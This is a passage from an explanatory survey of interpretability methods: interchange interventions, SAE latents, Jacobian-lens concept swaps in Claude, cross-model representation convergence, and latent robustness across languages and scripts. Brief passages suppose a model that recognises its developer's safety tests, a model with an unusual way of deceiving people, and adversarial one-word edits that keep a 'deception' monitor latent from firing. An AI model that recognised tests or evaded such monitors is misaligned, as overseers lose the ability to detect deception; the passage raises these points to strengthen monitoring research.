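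Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct answer is "no". A researcher takes the activations thought to encode the first pair's result from an input where that pair does not match, and patches them into the network. With the same change, the algorithm has two mismatches and answers "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers usually estimate it from randomly sampled inputs, because trying every combination is impractical.

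The result also depends on which translations the researcher allows. Distributed alignment search normally uses linear ones, which rotate the activation and assign some of the new coordinates to each variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof requires fairly weak conditions: the set of inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every output, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

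Roughly, this works because if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input completely. A sufficiently complicated translation can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and map the result to an activation that makes the network give the same answer, so the computation happens in the translation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states the philosophical consequence that, with no constraint on the translation, every neural network implements every algorithm, given some minimal conditions.

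Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned. In the matching task, linear translations worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, as if the third layer no longer contained the results for the two pairs. Nonlinear translations removed this difference. With the most complex ones, even a network with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy. For the name task, nonlinear translations perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models of several sizes, although these models could not do the task at all.

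These accuracies came from test examples that the translation had not seen, so testing on new examples is not enough to rule out the problem. However, for one algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of translation. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited amount of data.

Interventions on an SAE latent or a probe direction are linear, so the theorem does not make them trivial. It does show how much their value depends on assuming that the model stores the concept linearly. A researcher who needs a flexible translation should also fit the same kind of translation to an untrained network, and count only the trained model's improvement over that baseline.

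### Unspoken steps in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, provides one of the best demonstrations that models use named concepts. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives each word in the model's vocabulary a vector at each layer. The vector reflects how changes to an activation affect the model's tendency to output that word then or later, averaged over a thousand prompts.

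In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged. For instance, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would become one with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

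They repeated this with 50 factual questions that each required an unspoken intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are much more specific than a general loss of accuracy, because the later layers had to apply the rest of the question to the new concept.

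One alternative explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains some of "8". The researchers therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. The concept swaps took effect at layers about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each representation into a lens part, made from at most 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the lens part at its original value. So most of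 the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the lens part.

Another experiment showed that a concept can be present without being used for the task. The model read passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language that the model reported and the famous author it chose, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages. Swapping the word is a much better test of use than checking whether it appears, because the swap affected only some of the tasks, even though the word appeared about equally often in all of them.

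A fourth experiment tested whether many computations use the same vector. After "France" is swapped for "China", for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent when asked about each. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had been weak in the lens. The model may handle those concepts elsewhere, or the lens vectors may not match its representations closely enough.

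The swaps covered every token position and usually several layers, which is a larger change than the model would normally make by itself. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Even so, the evidence that the model uses "spider" in its reasoning is much stronger than evidence from amplification alone. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss a separate matter, the paper's broader comparison with the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in humans. They note that the paper evolved partly in response to their questions.

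### Controls for a claim of use

Each control should rule out a different explanation of why the output changed.

| Other explanation | Control | Expected result if the model uses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect | Change random directions and unrelated latents by the same amount | They do not produce the predicted answer |
| The edit creates an activation that the model never produces | Patch in a value from another input | The output matches the other input's concept |
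| The edit works through a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, and repeat the edit without its disconnected part | Both still have the effect |
| The edit inserts the answer directly | Swap the answer itself and compare the layers | The concept takes effect earlier |
| A flexible translation does the computation | Fit the same translation to an untrained network | It does much worse there |
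| The label names only a related concept | Use tasks in which the two concepts require different answers | The answers follow the labelled concept |

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model uses the concept of deception when it judges whether a speaker is trustworthy. She could take an SAE latent for deception and patch its value between matched stories in which the same false statement is either a lie or obvious sarcasm. If the model uses the concept, the patch should change its judgement of the speaker but not its answers about whether the statement is true. Amplifying the latent until the model distrusts everyone would be weak evidence. She should choose the latent and the strength of the intervention on one set of stories and report results on another. If a matched latent from a second SAE has the same effect, the result is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary.

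Negative results need controls as well. Harding's check that probes can no longer detect the original information helps catch a second copy of it. A positive control, such as a concept that the model is known to use, shows whether the procedure can detect use. In the example with the numbers a and b, patching both from honest text would change the result from 1 to 0 and reveal a dependence that patching either one alone would miss.

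## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same concepts

Training a second SAE on the same model can show whether a latent came from the first SAE's random initialization, while examining a second model can show whether a concept came from the first model's training. Two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B describe the same activations even if they disagree, but an SAE for Gemma and one for Llama may disagree and both be right, because the models may have learned different things. A feature can therefore be real in one model even if no other model has it. Agreement between models could show that models of this kind tend to learn a concept. Some researchers think it also shows that models are converging on the structure of the world.

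### Three claims about convergence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as universality. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence was a few simple visual features that appeared in several image models, and they called for more work.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality, of which people see only shadows. A photograph and its caption would be two shadows of the same thing. Their main evidence was that, as image models and language models get larger, the distances between their representations of different items become more similar across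 the two kinds of model.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that physical systems have natural summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, and that many kinds of mind will therefore come to use the same ones.

### Comparing models with different coordinates

Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs, or matching pictures and captions, and checking how similarly the models arrange them. They cannot compare directions across models as they do across dictionaries, because an activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, and even models of the same size use different axes.

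One measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, it takes the k closest other inputs in each model and calculates the share that appears in both lists. For n inputs and two unrelated models, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Another is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the average activation subtracted. In its linear form,

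CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two models each place six words along a line:

| | Lamp | Candle | Dog | Wolf | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

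Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only 0.25, because the lights and the animals are in different places.

### How much agreement survives correction

Raw similarity scores can make large models look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and that this baseline grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

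To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected version of a score s is

(s − c)/(1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

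In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA compares the whole layout, but it also depends on distances, which nearest-neighbour overlap ignores. To compare the whole layout without comparing distances, they joined all the items in each model into a tree, using the shortest links that connect everything, and counted the links that both trees contained. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher. The scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values when linked items also had to be a similar distance apart, under a rule that counted a link at only 37% if its two lengths differed by about 10%.

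The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. In the six-word example, the two trees share three of their five links, and all three join nearest neighbours. The tree scores are therefore good evidence that models agree on relations more than on distances, but weaker evidence that they agree on the overall layout, because so many of the links are local.

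A more serious limit is that the overlap between image models and language models shrinks as the collection grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap for k = 10 between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car, so both models would pick it. Among millions, an image model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models that used the same medium kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection cannot explain the whole fall.

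The agreement was stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k to 1% of the collection, which suggests that images and text share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Recent language models did not continue the trend Huh and colleagues had reported, at least when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Such agreement might support a label such as "animal", but it could not show that a model separates deception from sarcasm.

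### Matching latents across language models

Overlap and CKA compare whole layers and do not identify particular concepts. To compare models at a finer level, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran two models on the same text and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activation was most correlated with its own (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*). They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This left about 10–30% of the pairs in most comparisons, and 7% for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

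Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models. One measure finds the directions in the two spaces that correlate best and averages their correlations. For the best pair of layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A measure based on distances between latents gave only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. As with pictures and captions, the evidence for similar distances is weaker.

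The 10–30% figure can't be read as the share of features two models have in common, because the filters may have removed shared features, such as ones for punctuation, and they favoured pairs that already looked alike. The comparison of the Gemma models also used only 22,500 tokens, too few for rare latents to be active often. Differences between SAEs might produce a low figure even for two identical models. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for the same small model shared only 42% of their latents.

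A joint dictionary avoids some of these problems. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of latents for four language models of about a billion parameters each, all from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the same latent can have a different direction in each model. The joint dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its latents' activations also correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents that were trained separately and then matched.

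Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training rewards latents that let one model's activation reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues therefore also froze the dictionary and attached new models, training only an encoder, a decoder and constants for each. The frozen dictionary explained about 97–101% as much variance in the new models as their own SAEs did, and existing labels could carry over to them. This is better evidence that the dictionary is not limited to the original four models. But the new encoder learns to select latents that the original models have already selected, much as a probe learns from labels, so it could find information that the new model never uses.

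Ognev and colleagues found that scores for how clearly a label described a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, while a score for the latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. A label can therefore be right about the inputs in several models even though the latent affects the output differently in each.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* provides more direct evidence that models use the features they share, although only for image models. It extended a joint dictionary across layers as well as models. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to give 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models of a pair.

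### Moving concepts between models

If two models arrange concepts similarly, a concept from one should translate to the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translated text embeddings between models without matched examples, well enough to recover information about diseases from embeddings of patient records. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) did something similar with embeddings learned from different people's brain scans, using only rotations. These translations show that the arrangements have a lot in common, but they don't show that the models use them in the same way.

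Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, directly tested whether word vectors from different language models have similar effects. They used the Jacobian lens's word vectors, which reflect effects on the output. For each pair of models, they found the rotation that best aligned the vectors for 6,000 words, then applied it to the first model's vectors for 300 other words. Steering the second model with a rotated vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 words other than the target in much the same pattern as steering with its own vector for the same word. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones.

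They also used 19 image classifiers trained without any text to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In every pairing of a classifier with a language model, a rotated vector from the language model raised the intended category's score on average. The effect was only 23% as large as the effect of the classifier's own vector, and 20% when the transfer went from classifier to language model. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The effects therefore also transfer between text and image models, but again much better for broad categories than for fine distinctions.

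Like other steering results, these do not show that a model uses the direction at its ordinary strength.

### What the theorem on natural latents proves

A theorem could in principle show that different minds must share certain concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves one about natural latents, which are variables in a probabilistic model of the world. An SAE latent is instead a unit of the SAE, and nothing guarantees that it corresponds to a natural latent.

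Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the first and second 500 rolls of a loaded die. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** Either observation alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The bias of the die approximately meets both. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second 500 rolls from the first 500, and either half gives a good estimate of the bias.

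Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves but explain them with different variables. Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob uses any variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Everything the halves have in common must go through Bob's variable, and this includes Alice's latent, because she can work it out from either half.

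The theorem also shows that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the first half of the rolls as his variable, because once he knows every roll in it, the first half gives him no further information about the second. The guarantee therefore requires the first half alone to determine Alice's variable. The same argument applies to the second half, so Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of both results that allow small errors.

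The theorem does not prove that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if each observation determines the same quantity and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. The theorem also does not show that Bob has a separate concept for Alice's latent. If Bob memorises the first 500 rolls, his memory determines a good estimate of the bias even if he has never calculated one. In a neural network, working out the concept from such a memory might take a complicated function, and Sutter and colleagues showed how far such a function can produce an apparent match by itself. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

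The conditions help distinguish concepts that models are likely to share from those they may not. A reader can usually tell the language of a passage from either half, so any variable that accounts for everything the two halves have in common must determine the language. A lie may be detectable only from a contradiction between the halves, so the theorem does not guarantee the same for deception.

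### Shared data or a shared world

Separately trained models may agree because they share influences that could lead them all to the same mistake. People write the text, take the photographs and choose the categories in their training data, and most of the models in these studies are transformers with similar training objectives. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would need a task-based test. The inputs used for the comparison also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives.

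Murphy and Brostow's experiments suggest that simple word statistics could account for much of the similarity between separately trained models. They changed what Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, reported seeing in a photograph. To turn a dog into an elephant, for example, they took a language model's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog", rotated it to match Qwen3-VL's vectors, and added it. This worked in 87% of tests, or 74% when they limited the rotation to 300 dimensions. They then tried GloVe vectors, which also have 300 dimensions but come only from counts of which words appear near each other. These worked in 51% of tests, about two-thirds of the success rate of the 300-dimension rotation. The language models' vectors worked more often, but those models had also learned mostly from human writing.

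The image classifiers had seen no text, which rules out one form of the shared-data explanation. But people had chosen the classifiers' 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs. Image models trained without labels did not show the same alignment in their effects, although their activations did align with those of language models. This would be expected if human categories were responsible, but it is not decisive, because the Jacobian lens needs an output to work from and these models had only a simple classifier that the researchers added afterwards.

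Architecture seems less likely to be the whole explanation. One of the models that Ognev and colleagues attached to their frozen dictionary uses a different form of attention in three-quarters of its layers, yet the dictionary explained about 97% as much of that model's variance as the model's own SAE did. That model also learned from human text, however, so the result doesn't rule out shared training data as an explanation.

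Better evidence would come from models that learn about the same things from different sources. Cookery writing groups tomatoes with cucumbers, while plant DNA would group them with potatoes, their close relatives. If a language model and a model trained only on DNA both represented the tomato's botanical family, their agreement would be hard to attribute to the habits of cooks. Researchers could also change a convention in the text without changing the facts, for example by training a model on recipes that consistently treat tomatoes as fruit. If the model's concept of a tomato changed with the wording, that concept would come from the text. Networks with random weights would again provide a baseline.

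Both explanations can be partly true, since human writing is largely about the world. Even perfect agreement between models on a concept would not show that it is the only good one. Botanists and cooks group tomatoes differently, each correctly for their purposes, and models trained for different purposes could reasonably differ in the same way.

### What agreement between models can support

Suppose researchers find a concept of deception in nine of ten language models. This is good evidence that models trained on similar text tend to learn the concept, whether or not it reflects anything beyond the text. It is also a reason to expect the concept in an eleventh model. But it does not show that the nine models use the concept, or that the eleventh would.

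Requiring agreement between models could also hide the features that matter most for safety. A company might train a model on private data that includes its own safety tests, and the model might learn to recognise those tests. No other model would have a feature for recognising them, so a search for shared concepts would discard it. The same problem arises if one model learns an unusual way of deceiving people.

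Agreement between models is more useful for choosing which concepts to test than for showing that a particular model relies on them. A researcher could take a deception latent from a dictionary trained jointly on ten models, find its direction in the model she is studying, and patch it between matched texts. If the model's judgements did not change, and a positive control worked, she would have little reason to say that this model relies on the latent, even if the other nine share it.

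## Whether a concept survives changes of wording, language and medium

If a latent represents deception, it should be active on a lie in formal English, slang, Hindi and perhaps a comic strip (sensitivity). It should also be inactive on texts that only resemble lies, such as sarcastic remarks (specificity). A latent that was active on every input would pass every sensitivity test, so changing the wording or language shows little unless the researcher also tests texts that only resemble lies.

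In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet on errors in code and in English. It was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on errors such as division by zero, so they concluded that it represented errors in code, not typos. Another latent was active on a function's name when the function added two numbers, but not when a function with the same name multiplied them, so spelling cannot explain the difference.

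The Golden Gate Bridge latent is less specific. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on other monuments and similar bridges. The post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the latent is active. Both descriptions can be right if strong activations are a small minority. The label then needs a threshold, such as "about the Golden Gate Bridge when strongly active".

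### New texts of the same kind

A latent can have a good label and still fail to activate on many of the texts the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents activate without using labels, so that a bad label would not make a latent look insensitive. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activated it and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it.

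In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, most latents did well. But of 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Chance is unlikely to explain those 23. If the ten texts were independent, a latent that normally responded to 80% of such texts would respond to two or fewer of the ten about once in 13,000 tries. The new texts also resembled the real examples. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

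Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries with a million. It also fell as dictionaries got wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tried, including Matryoshka.

These scores may be too high. Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or that needed a longer context, which excluded 79% of the latents they sampled at the largest width. The new texts also imitate the old ones, so they cover only the same range of cases. If every example for a "deception" latent described financial fraud, the language model would write ten more examples of financial fraud, and the latent could score 1 without responding to any other kind of lie.

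### One changed word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model replace one word of a text with a synonym and compared the most active latents before and after. Across five dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two sets overlapped by only 66–73% on average, but the five strongest latents they tracked for each text always stayed active. Under ordinary rewording, a claim about one strong latent is therefore safer than a claim that relies on the full set of most active latents.

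The results were very different when an automated search chose the new word to disturb the latents. A single change could nearly double a text's overlap with an unrelated text, or cut its overlap with the original to roughly 20–30%. About 90% of attempts to switch off particular latents succeeded. Linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful, still worked on the altered texts, missing at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. The activations therefore still contained this information after the latents had changed.

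The search targeted the latents, so this result does not show that probes are harder to fool. A search aimed at a probe might fool it too. But anyone who monitors a model with a "deception" latent should assume that a determined person could write a prompt that keeps the latent from activating.

### Adding an adjective

If the active latents were a list of the concepts present, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should add latents without removing the ones for "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", placing up to five adjectives before each noun and checking which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

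Some of this loss is unavoidable in a TopK dictionary, where a new latent can become active only if another drops out, but other designs lost latents too. Absorption could explain the losses if a latent for "yellow shovel" took over from the general one, but Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them.

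The loss rate also counts every latent that was active on the noun, and many of these may have nothing to do with shovels. For example, one latent might respond to any noun directly after "a", and it should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The result is good evidence against treating a set of active latents as a list of concepts. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular "shovel" latent stays active, which a researcher would have to check by following that latent.

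### The same concept in other languages

Translation changes nearly every token. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any bracketed English. The bridge latent was the most active on average in every example. A famous name is a fairly easy case, though, because languages often borrow it. In the Greek sentence, for example, "Golden Gate" is spelled out in Greek letters.

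In 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a relative of the SAE, they found latents for "opposite" and for smallness that were active in all three languages, along with others that tracked the language. When they replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The swap needed about six times the normal strength, so it is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. The researchers also compared the latents active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and Haiku shared more latents between languages than a smaller model did.

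Grammar is a harder test, because languages mark a plural or a past tense very differently. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained a probe for each concept in each language and found the 32 latents that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these latents were the same across languages. Different concepts shared about 14% of their latents on average, although "masculine" and "singular" shared 41%, probably because many languages mark both with a single word form.

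Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every latent that mattered in at least two languages. The average accuracy of the probes for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%. This shows that the probes relied on shared latents, but not that Llama did. In a separate experiment, they set one latent to an artificial value while the model translated a sentence. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other concepts, which is some evidence that the model uses such latents. They also noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

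The dictionary's training text can affect how much sharing researchers find between languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English represent the links between languages weakly, which would hide some sharing. Such a dictionary could also exaggerate sharing. Suppose a model marks plurals along (1, 0) in English and along (0.8, 0.6) in French. A latent that reads only the English direction would still activate on French plurals, at strength 0.8, and a researcher would count it as shared. A dictionary trained on both languages might learn two latents. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English text, so both biases are possible.

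### The same language in another script

Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, with an exact conversion between them, so a researcher can change every letter of a text without changing a word. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) did this with 30 sentences and their paraphrases in five Gemma 3 models. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

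| Compared with the original sentence | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentence, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If each text activated 100 latents, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that two texts shared about 73 of them, and an overlap of 0.28 about 44. Switching scripts changed the active latents slightly less than rewording the sentence did. This does not prove that the latents track meaning, because the two scripts keep the same words in the same order. The 0.47 for a paraphrase in the other script is better evidence, since neither the letters nor the wording match and training text would rarely pair such sentences. The overlap between scripts for the same sentence was 0.50 in the smallest model and 0.65 in the largest, while for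 unrelated sentences it was 0.42 in the smallest and 0.21 in the largest.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to have found the opposite. They converted Hindi and other languages to Latin letters and compared the neurons and latents most closely associated with each version. For the Latin-letter versions, the overlap with the ordinary script was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero.

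The two results are compatible, because Verma and colleagues chose units that respond selectively to one language, while Karne counted every active latent. A model can have separate latents for recognising Hindi in each script and shared latents for the text's subject. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also found latents for particular languages that could identify a text's language about as well as a standard tool. In addition, Serbian text commonly appears in both scripts, whereas Hindi romanised by a fixed set of rules is probably rare in training data. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the units, the models' generated text depended most on those that stayed the same under superficial changes.

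### Whether the shared space is English

Researchers who agree that languages share concepts inside a model disagree about whether those concepts are essentially English. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to show which words it would predict there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) found that intermediate activations in Llama 2 were closer to the English word than to the correct word in the input language. It concludes that the model works with concepts, but that these lie closer to English words. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) goes further and concludes that models make decisions about meaning in a space close to English, whatever the input and output languages.

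Other results suggest that the bias depends on the model. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), English words dominated the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA 2 when the questions were in Chinese, but BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, showed a more varied mixture. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that the same kind of shared space formed even without English.

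The logit lens can mislead here because it translates every activation into words. Suppose a language-neutral concept of largeness lies along (1, 0), and the model scores words by taking the dot product of an activation with (0.9, 0.1) for "big" and (0.6, 0.8) for the French "grand". At a middle layer the activation is (1, 0), so "big" scores 0.9 and "grand" 0.6. The lens therefore shows the English word, although the concept is neutral and "big" is only the closer match. A later layer adds (0, 1) because the text is French. Now "big" scores 1.0 and "grand" 1.4, so the model outputs the French word.

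Anthropic's findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar. The latents for concepts worked across languages, but they had stronger direct connections to English words, which made English the default output. The shared space therefore seems to contain concepts that several languages use, with an advantage for whichever language dominated the training text. It is less clear when the model chooses its language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* changed the output language by altering a few latents in the final layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used interventions to map these steps layer by layer, and places the choice of language before the choice of content. Both results could hold if a model settles on a language early but converts concepts into that language's words only at the end.

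A sharper test of whether a model works through English words would use distinct meanings that English covers with one word. French uses "léger" for light in weight and "clair" for light in colour. A model that passed through the English word "light" should sometimes give "foncé" (dark) as the opposite of "léger", instead of "lourd" (heavy). An English slant in the concepts themselves would be harder to detect, and Brinkmann and colleagues think it likely in models trained mostly on English. A "deception" latent might then work on Hindi text but separate lies from polite falsehoods as English speakers would.

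### Latents that respond to pictures

Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent and several others were also active on relevant pictures. Anthropic describes latents for cities, people and chemical elements that respond both to images and to names in many languages. The dictionary was trained only on text, so the link between pictures and words must already have been in Claude's activations.

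A model could acquire such a link through joint training on text and images, by developing a concept that helps with both. Developers can also add an adapter to a finished language model. The adapter is a small network that converts an image model's output into input the language model can handle. It can succeed by giving the language model roughly the same input a caption would. Text latents would then activate on pictures even if the language model had learned nothing new about pictures.

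In both cases the latent is active on the picture, and later layers may use it. But with an adapter, agreement between text and pictures is weaker evidence for a concept that does not depend on text, because the adapter has already mapped the picture into the representations the model uses for text. Researchers could estimate how much of the agreement an adapter explains by fitting one to a language model with frozen weights. If that model's text latents responded to pictures just as well as a jointly trained model's do, joint training would not be needed to explain the agreement.

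Tests with pictures should also include look-alikes. The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is a red suspension bridge too, and a Golden Gate Bridge latent should be much less active on it. The tests should leave out photographs that show the bridge's name on a sign, since a model could pass by reading the sign. These checks matter because links between text and images may be coarse, as they were between the separately trained models in Murphy and Brostow's experiments.

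### When a latent fails or passes

A latent that tracks a concept rather than surface form may still fail to activate in another language. The concept itself may differ between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and that languages often give the same noun different genders. A different latent may also represent the concept in the other language, as happens in feature splitting, or the model may be bad at that language. For a latent that activates on lies in English but not in Hindi, a researcher could first ask the model to identify lies in Hindi. If it can, she could test whether a probe trained on English lies also works on Hindi ones. A probe that works would suggest that the dictionary is missing a latent that covers lies in both languages.

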